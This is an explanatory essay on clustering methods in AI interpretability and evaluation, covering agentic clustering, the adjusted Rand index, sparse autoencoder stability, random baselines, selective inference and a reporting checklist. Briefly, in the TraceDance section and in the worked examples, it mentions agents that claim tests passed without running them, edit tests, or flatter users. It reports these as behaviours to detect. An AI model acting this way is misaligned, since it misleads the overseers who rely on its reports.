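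*Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) clustered the activations of BERT, an early transformer, for words in context and compared the clusters with categories that linguists already used, such as parts of speech. Some clusters matched, but others, including demographic groups and kinds of animal, didn't follow any existing scheme. Many combined meaning with grammar or the form of the word. A study that started from the linguists' categories would have missed the demographic groups, where the researchers also saw signs of bias. However, the data-driven approach required people to read the clusters and label them.

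### Clustering for a stated purpose

Some newer methods ask the user to describe the purpose of the clustering in words and let language models do the grouping. In *Agentic Clustering* (Löwe and Silcock, 2026), the user can write an instruction such as "cluster by issue type" and give a range for the number of clusters. Six or seven copies of a language model each read a random sample of the texts and draft a set of categories. Another copy merges the drafts, and others test the result on unseen texts and propose changes. A cheaper model then assigns every text to a category, using only the categories' names and descriptions. The user chooses features through the written instruction, much as they would with a facet.

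Two tests used the same 2,974 requests to a voice assistant, one with 60 labels for what the user wanted done and the other with 18 labels for the general area, such as calendars. Given the right number of clusters, Löwe and Silcock's system scored an ARI of 0.74 on the 60 labels and 0.73 on the 18, while k-means on embeddings from a language model scored 0.40 and 0.49. K-means used the same embeddings in both tests, so only the number of clusters could change to suit the purpose.

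To see how much the instruction mattered, Löwe and Silcock ran the system without it on all seven of their data sets. They gave the system the same range for the number of clusters with and without the instruction.

| Data set | ARI with instruction | ARI without |
|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 (assistant requests) | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| 20 Newsgroups (forum posts) | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| MASSIVE, 18 areas | 0.62 | 0.60 |
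| StackExchange (question titles) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| GoEmotions (emotions in comments) | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Banking77 (bank queries) | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| MASSIVE, 60 requests | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The average loss without the instruction was 0.05, but all of it came from CLINC150. Across the other six data sets, the system did very slightly better without the instruction. Results on CLINC150 also varied the most by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.229 over three runs of the full system. CLINC150 contains 1,000 requests that belong to no category, and the system sometimes invented categories for them. One run placed 711 of them in clusters and another only 109. The table reports a single run for each condition, so it can't show that the instruction helped.

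The range also revealed much of the purpose, because a program told to find about 60 clusters will look for finer distinctions than one told to find about 18, whatever else it is told. Runs with an instruction but no range provide more convincing evidence. On the same 2,974 requests, the system found 57 clusters when asked about specific requests and 16 when asked about general areas. This test also has a weakness, because the coordinating model's prompt apparently included the data set's name, and the model may have known something about the data from its training.

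This flexibility adds to the cost. At normal rates, the language models that built the categories would have cost $224 to $292 for the seven data sets, compared with 39 cents for the embeddings. Löwe and Silcock therefore recommend running the system on a flat-rate subscription.

### Discovering first, then fixing the list

TraceDance, the system for turning recorded agent sessions into tests, uses both kinds of features for different jobs. To describe what people use agents for, Min and colleagues had a language model write one short phrase for each session's subject area and another for its type of task. They embedded the phrases and ran k-means on the two sets separately, with 20 clusters each. A session about finance can therefore join one cluster for its subject and another for its task, without either outweighing the other in a combined distance measure.

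For undesirable behaviours, the researchers wanted categories that would stay the same from one test to the next. A language model first read 20,000 set-aside sessions and listed anything that looked wrong. A stronger model then grouped the findings that meant the same thing. From these data-driven groups, the researchers picked the recurring ones that a program could locate from recorded events, such as error messages or the order of commands. They reviewed a specification for each and kept 28 for their evaluation, so the final categories were an expert selection from data-driven candidates.

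A stable catalogue lets researchers compare models. Min and colleagues placed nine models in situations where another agent had gone wrong and graded what each would do next. On average, the models passed 67.9 per cent of the tests that required a correctly formed command, but only 8.1 per cent of those that required a check before going ahead.

When a user describes a behaviour that isn't in the catalogue, the system writes a new specification and tests it on the recorded sessions. This worked for eight of nine requests, though five of them needed revisions first. One request was for sessions in which the agent failed to update a list of required software. The first version of the specification selected sessions in which the agent later edited that list, so it excluded the sessions it should have found. It matched only three sessions, while the corrected version matched 32.

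The catalogue can still include only behaviours that a program can find. Min and colleagues exclude anything that would require a person or a language model to read every session, because that would cost too much. The catalogue includes claiming that the tests passed without running them, since the commands are on record. It doesn't include flattering the user, which may show up in the record only in the words themselves.

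## How the categories are validated

A clustering program returns groups even when the data contain none, no matter who chose the features. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026), a survey, points out that splitting a uniform population can create large apparent contrasts between the parts. Researchers therefore need further evidence before they treat a cluster as a category. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

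| Test | What a pass shows | How a poor category can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Separation | Members are closer to each other than to other items, on these features | The gap reflects something trivial, such as length |
| Stability | The clusters don't depend on one seed, sample or algorithm | A trivial difference returns every time |
| Agreement with known labels | The features contain a distinction that people already draw | The label was among the model's inputs, or nearly every item has the same label |
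| Recognition by people or language models | A reader can use the description to pick out members | The description matches surface wording, or readers see only the clearest examples |
| Prediction on new data | Membership carries information about something that didn't form the cluster | A related property, such as topic, does the predicting |
| Intervention | Changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour | The change affects other things too, or a random change works as well |
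| Practical use | People or systems do better with the categories than without them | Almost any grouping would have helped |

A category doesn't have to pass every test. The phases of a gait have no gaps between them, so they may fail the first test and still be real, and someone who only wants to browse conversations may not need to run an intervention. But the tests a category passes should support the claim made about it. A high silhouette score, for example, doesn't show that a cluster corresponds to a cause of cheating.

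### Comparing two groupings

Researchers test a clustering's stability, or its agreement with known labels, by comparing two groupings of the same items. Counting the items in the right group is awkward when the groupings have different numbers of clusters, so the adjusted Rand index (ARI) counts pairs of items instead.

With $n$ items there are $N = n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Let $P$ be the number of pairs that the first grouping puts together, $Q$ the number that the second puts together, and $a$ the number that both do. If the groupings were unrelated, $a$ would average $PQ/N$. The index is

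$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{a - PQ/N}{\tfrac12(P+Q) - PQ/N}$$

Suppose a person labels agent runs 1, 2 and 3 as cheating and runs 4, 5 and 6 as honest, and an algorithm returns the clusters {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. Six runs make 15 pairs. The labels put 6 pairs together and the clusters put 7 together. They agree on four of these: the three pairs among runs 1, 2 and 3, and the pair of 5 and 6. Chance would give 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, so

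$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{4 - 2.8}{6.5 - 2.8} = 0.32$$

Only run 4 is out of place, so the accuracy is 83 per cent. That sounds much better than 0.32, but 40 per cent of random splits of the runs into groups of four and two would be just as accurate.

The index also penalises excessive splitting. If the algorithm put every run in its own cluster, no cluster would mix cheating and honest runs, but the ARI would be 0. The ARI can also be negative, as it is between the two ways of pairing the original four agent runs, by steps and by edits, where it is −0.5.

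### When two algorithms agree

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (October 2026) included a test of stability across algorithms in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*. They trained a model to plan a car's path from a front camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right), then trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 latents on the planner's final activations.

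They clustered the latents by their patterns of activity across 106,360 driving scenes. They kept 258 latents that were active neither very rarely nor most of the time, linked any two whose on-off patterns had a correlation of at least 0.35, and treated each connected group of three or more as a cluster. This gave four clusters containing 161 latents in total. A second algorithm, which needs no correlation threshold, assigned 94.3 per cent of the latents to the same cluster as the first method did.

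This is evidence that the four clusters don't depend on one way of grouping the correlations. However, the number of clusters changed with the threshold. At 0.20 nearly all the latents merged into a single cluster, and at 0.40 there were six, two of them tiny.

Agreement between the two algorithms can't validate the features, because both used the same correlations between the same latents. If those latents had mostly recorded something irrelevant, such as the weather, both algorithms would probably have found weather clusters. In the simple case of the four agent runs, k-means and hierarchical clustering both pair the runs by length when given the raw numbers. Their ARI is a perfect 1, yet neither separates out the runs that edited tests. To test the choice of features, a researcher has to change them, for example by using another layer or retraining the autoencoder. Gagvani and colleagues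 report only one random seed for their autoencoder.

### Latents that change with the seed

Retraining a sparse autoencoder can change its latents substantially. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. Latents have no natural order, so an algorithm paired them one-to-one across the two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity. It ran once on the directions that activate the latents and once on the directions the latents add when rebuilding the activations. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

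Only 42 per cent of latents were shared between seeds for Pythia-160M, and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B, whose autoencoder had about four times as many latents. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so a single autoencoder can miss properties that a person would recognise. Overlap was higher for smaller autoencoders and with longer training. Paulo and Belrose conclude that latents are a useful way to divide up activations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

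Later work suggests that the unshared latents matter less than their number implies. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other autoencoders. This rate is higher than in the earlier study partly because these autoencoders were smaller, and perhaps because only one of a latent's two directions had to match. Most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the other autoencoders or hardly any. Removing unstable latents barely affected how well the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. The unstable latents also tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

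The unstable latents from different seeds also covered much the same region of activation space, although their individual directions differed, just as two grids drawn at different angles can cover the same floor. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) similarly found nearly identical overall results with three seeds, even though individual latents differed.

How much the random seed affects clustering probably depends on the similarity measure. Distances between reconstructed activations should change little from one seed to another. The number of latents two texts share, which Jiang and colleagues used to compare texts, could change more because it depends on how each training run divides the activation space into latents.

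More training data also makes an autoencoder's latents more reproducible, but the usual quality scores don't show when there is enough. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on the model Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents with a strict match in the reference rose from 2 per cent with 5 million tokens to 29 per cent with 50 million. Yet the 5-million-token version reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the latents will converge with more data under certain conditions, including that there is only one best set of latents and that training can find it. Nobody knows whether real models meet those conditions.

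Venhoff and colleagues found high stability with only 15 latents, but that stability doesn't carry over to the large autoencoders that supply features in other studies.

### Recovering a label that the model already had

Gagvani and colleagues also compared their clusters with known labels. They assigned each scene to the cluster with the most active latents and, by majority vote, named two clusters "straight", one "left" and one "right". These names matched the route instruction in 98.3 per cent of scenes.

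The overall accuracy of 98.3 per cent is less impressive because most of the scenes were straight driving. Accuracy was 99.8 per cent for straight scenes, 92.9 for left turns and 86.4 for right turns. For these to average 98.3, between about 78 and 89 per cent of the scenes must have been straight. A program that always answered "straight" would have scored that much, so the results for turns are better evidence.

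The greater problem is that the route instruction was one of the model's inputs. Recovering it from the clusters shows, unsurprisingly, that the final activations still contain the instruction, but not that the model formed a concept of turning from its visual input. The same problem applies to the clusters' separation of slow from fast straight driving, because the model also received the car's recent speed.

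The researchers checked how much the latents depended on the image by running 9,000 images with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories. The instruction alone accounted for 26.1 per cent of the variation in the latents, the motion history for 24.0 per cent and the image for 14.3 per cent. The image accounted for another 18.5 per cent in combination with the other inputs. So the latents carry visual information, but the researchers named the clusters after the route and the speed.

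The researchers also looked at the 50 scenes that activated each cluster most strongly, and found that all 50 had the same route instruction. This is a weak test, because the single large cluster at the 0.20 threshold also passed it. The researchers had rejected that cluster for mixing different kinds of driving. The 50 strongest scenes are less than 0.05 per cent of the total. A random sample of a cluster's members would be a better guide to what the cluster contains.

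### Descriptions that also fit random networks

Researchers often check whether a latent is interpretable by having one language model describe it and another use the description to predict where the latent is active. Venhoff and colleagues scored the consistency of their reasoning categories in a similar way.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies that had learned nothing because their weights had been replaced with random numbers. The interpretability scores of the trained and random versions largely overlapped for the largest model, but the gap was wider for the smallest models. As a further control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

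A random network may still pass along which word it has received, which would explain these results. A latent that responds only to "file" is easy to describe and can arise in an untrained network. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract, but in random models most latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The researchers claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something extra in trained models, not that they find nothing extra.

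In a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, other researchers mostly accepted the result but blamed the scoring method. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it had not corrected for the number of tests.) One commenter would "strongly bet" that latents from random networks are of much worse quality. Another recalled that Anthropic had tried a random one-layer model in 2023 and found many single-word latents, but few others that made sense. These replies fit the paper, which also found a difference in quality that the scores did not reflect.

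*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later showed the same problem in other tests. Its baselines use a normally trained language model, but part of the autoencoder is random. In one version, each latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. This autoencoder scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for a fully trained one, and 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept from a single latent. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

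However, "close to its starting point" is defined fairly loosely. The rule allowed a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, and the rest of the autoencoder could adapt freely. When the researchers froze the directions completely, one type of autoencoder explained only 58 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 85 per cent after full training. Training the directions therefore helps the autoencoder explain more of the variation, though some popular scores hardly reflect this improvement.

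*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared autoencoder latents with a baseline of random directions for detecting whether a model had undergone supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers). The latents gave a signal about 16 standard deviations beyond the differences between ordinary training runs, but the random directions gave an equally strong one. The researchers concluded that the detection was real but that they could not learn anything about the trained latents from it. They tried only one set of random directions.

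Some methods do pass the test of finding few or no interpretable properties in randomly initialised models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for such properties directly in the activations of three models, without an autoencoder. When the models were randomly initialised, none of the 175 properties tested reached the study's threshold in two of them, and only 11 did in the third.

The same check would be easy to apply to clusters of reasoning sentences. Averaging a random network's activations over a sentence would preserve a lot of information about its words. If those averages also produced a cluster that a language model named "Stating Known Equations", the original cluster would be poor evidence about how the trained model reasons.

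### Testing clusters on the data that formed them

Researchers often support a clustering by showing that the clusters differ significantly on some feature, but this test is circular if that feature helped to form the clusters.

Suppose a researcher draws 100 numbers from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k-means splits them into two clusters near the middle. The upper half will average about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8. A t-test compares this difference of 1.6 with the spread inside each half, which is only about 0.6 because each half contains only the numbers on its side of the split. This gives a $t$ of about 13, far beyond any usual threshold for significance, even though all the numbers came from the same distribution.

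Splitting the data does not solve this problem, as Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) explain in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*. If a researcher clusters half the data, assigns the other half to the nearest clusters, and tests only the second half, the assignment still uses the feature being tested. In the example, new numbers above the dividing line would go to the upper cluster and those below it to the lower, so the difference of 1.6 would reappear.

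Their correction takes into account that the researcher would never have tested these two clusters if the algorithm hadn't returned them. If $d$ is the observed distance between the clusters' averages, the corrected p-value is, in outline,

$$p = \Pr\bigl(D \ge d \;\big|\; \text{the algorithm returns these two clusters}\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the distance that would arise in new data if the true averages were equal. To calculate it, the method imagines pushing the two clusters together or pulling them apart, with everything else held fixed, and works out at which distances the algorithm would still return them. In one of their illustrations, the observed distance is 4 and the clusters survive at any distance of 2.8 or more. The fair comparison is therefore between 4 and other distances above 2.8, not all distances from zero up.

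The corrected p-value can be much larger than the ordinary one. Suppose there are two features and the noise is such that $\Pr(D \ge x) = e^{-x^2/2}$. The ordinary p-value for a distance of 4 is $e^{-8}$, or 0.0003. The corrected one is $e^{-8}/e^{-3.92}$, or 0.017, which is about 50 times as large.

Chen and Witten (2022) extended the method to k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, and *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) adapts it to test one feature at a time. *Statistical Testing Framework for Clustering Pipelines by Selective Inference* (2026) extends it to a whole sequence of analysis steps. In one of its examples, an ordinary test found a significant difference in customers' spending on sweets between two clusters, while the corrected test rightly found none.

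The original method assumes that the noise is normally distributed, independent and equally spread on every feature, which is unlikely to be true of activations. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* describes a more flexible approach, in which researchers simulate data with only one group, run the entire analysis on them, and see how large the differences between clusters become. This approach depends on the simulated data being realistic in other ways. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) instead adds a little randomness to the clustering, which makes real differences easier to detect and shows how much the number of clusters varies between runs.

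*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) searched one part of its data for groups that the algorithm might treat differently, then measured the bias in those groups on another part. A test like this needs no correction as long as the tested quantity, here the bias measure, doesn't influence which group each new person is assigned to. The audit also warns that testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm.

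### Reporting the best of several features

Choosing the most impressive of several results creates a similar bias. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports simulations in which ordinary 90 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between two clusters contained the true value only 37 per cent of the time when the data were pure noise. Intervals for the highest-scoring of several equal candidates contained the true value less than 1 per cent of the time. Both figures were close to 90 per cent when there was a strong real signal, so the bias is largest when the evidence is weak.

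In *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, Salvi and Wolfson (2026) gave two language models 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts and recorded how often the computer's processor slowed down to limit heat or power. They proposed that if emotional prompts affected this signal, the effect would be a machine counterpart to the brain signals that accompany consciousness in people. They calculated five features from each recording, ran k-means with two clusters on each feature separately, and checked whether the clusters matched the type of prompt.

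The best feature for the larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, was the slope of the signal over time, with an accuracy of 60.9 per cent. Random labels averaged 53.1 per cent in the researchers' own test, above the 50 per cent the paper gives as chance, because naming clusters by majority vote always selects the higher of two possible scores.

Salvi and Wolfson only partly corrected for their choice of feature. They calculated five features, kept the four that pointed in the same direction in at least six of eight runs, and multiplied the p-values by four. However, they selected those four using the same data that they then tested. They also recorded other signals and focused on the one that differed between conditions. They ran the random-label test only on the best feature.

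A stricter correction for these choices would make little difference to the slope, because its uncorrected p-value is about two in a million. But that p-value is valid only if the 320 trials are independent, and they are not. The same 40 prompts appeared in all eight runs, and the 20 trials of one type in each run shared a single start-up of the computer. A cautious alternative is to count each run once. The slope was higher for neutral prompts in seven of the eight runs, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time. Variance was higher for neutral prompts in all eight runs, which gives a p-value of 0.008, or 0.04 after correction for five features. If the researchers calculated the same five features for the two other active signals, correcting for all 15 would raise it to 0.12. This test ignores the size of the differences, so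 the effect may still be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the published p-values suggest.

The second experiment didn't confirm the slope as the best feature. The researchers ran all 20 prompts of one type without restarting the model in between, and repeated this in 20 sessions. The slope now showed practically no difference, and the only significant feature was the average rate of slowing, which had been the worst of the five in the first experiment. This is a poor basis for calling the results consistent, though it isn't strictly a failure to replicate, because the two experiments measured different things.

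Even a reliable difference wouldn't justify the name "emotional", because the two sets of prompts also differed in vocabulary, tense and sentence structure, as the researchers acknowledge. They suggest asking the model to copy out the emotional prompts. If the signal stayed the same, the words alone could explain it.

### Changing the supposed cause

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) gives an early and clear example of an intervention in image recognition. It introduced a method called SpRAy, which computes a heatmap for each image of the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's decision. SpRAy then uses these heatmaps as features for spectral clustering, which groups the images by the regions the classifier relied on.

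For an older type of classifier trained to recognise horses, some clusters showed a sensible strategy, detecting a horse and rider. In others, the classifier relied on a small source tag, a kind of watermark, that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection. The researchers tested this by editing images. Removing the tag from a horse photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and adding it to a photograph of a car made the classifier label the image "horse".

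The edits are strong evidence because they changed very little besides the tag. But they don't validate every boundary between the clusters. SpRAy put upright and wide photographs with the tag in separate clusters because the heatmaps record position, but most people would count both as reliance on the same tag.

Interventions inside a model are harder to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether changing an autoencoder's latents could alter one fact, such as which country a model places Paris in, while leaving others intact. The autoencoder with nearly random directions scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72, and even completely random directions scored about 0.6. A successful edit therefore shows that the latents give some control over the model, but it doesn't show that they match the model's own concepts.

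Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn green traffic lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which latents changed. They then strengthened those latents and measured how much braking the planned path involved. The direction of the effect matched in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and the correlation was only 0.17. They changed latents one at a time, so the experiment doesn't test the four clusters. A more direct test would be to strengthen the whole "left" cluster while the instruction was to drive straight, and see whether the planned path turned left.

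### Whether the groups help anyone

A category can pass all these tests and still not help the people who need it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in algorithms that look for groups of similar items on which a model makes many errors. They showed 15 people 40 groups of images from two such algorithms and asked them to suggest where an object-detection model performed poorly. The groups gave some benefit over a simple baseline, but participants had trouble turning them into correct hypotheses.

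A group of errors can be coherent and easy to name, yet still suggest a wrong conclusion about the model. Suppose a group contains 20 photographs of bicycles at night, and the model missed the bicycle in all of them. The algorithm selected these images partly because they were errors, so they don't show how often the model fails at night. It may have succeeded on 500 other night photographs that the reader never saw. Reviewers can estimate the failure rate by collecting new photographs that fit the description and measuring the model's errors on them.

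The Dutch audit went further by measuring its groups on separate data, with 42,920 people in one year's test and 7,796 in another's. It tested whether the groups differed, but not whether reviewers given the groups made better judgements than reviewers without them.

Tests of practical use also need a baseline. Gagvani and colleagues added a component that used their autoencoder's latents to help the driving model choose between possible paths, which reduced its error by 3.44 per cent. But an identical component that used the original activations achieved 80 per cent of that improvement, and one with a randomly initialised encoder that learned during training reduced the error by 2.86 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore came from adding a trained component, and only a small part from the autoencoder.

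### A checklist for reporting a clustering

1. State what the clusters are for, what counts as one item, and every feature, including the model, layer, scaling and compression. If a language model wrote descriptions, publish the prompt.
2. Give the size of each cluster and the share of items that belong to none.
3. Repeat the analysis with different seeds, samples and settings, and report the ARI between the results. Then change the features.
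4. Run the same procedure on a random network, or on simulated data with only one group.
5. Name clusters from random members as well as the clearest ones, and report how many members fit the name.
6. List everything tried, including the features and settings that gave worse results, and test the winner on new data.
7. Don't test for differences on the features that formed the clusters unless the test corrects for it.
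8. Compare any intervention or practical benefit with what a random or simpler grouping achieves.
9. Say in advance what result would count against the category.
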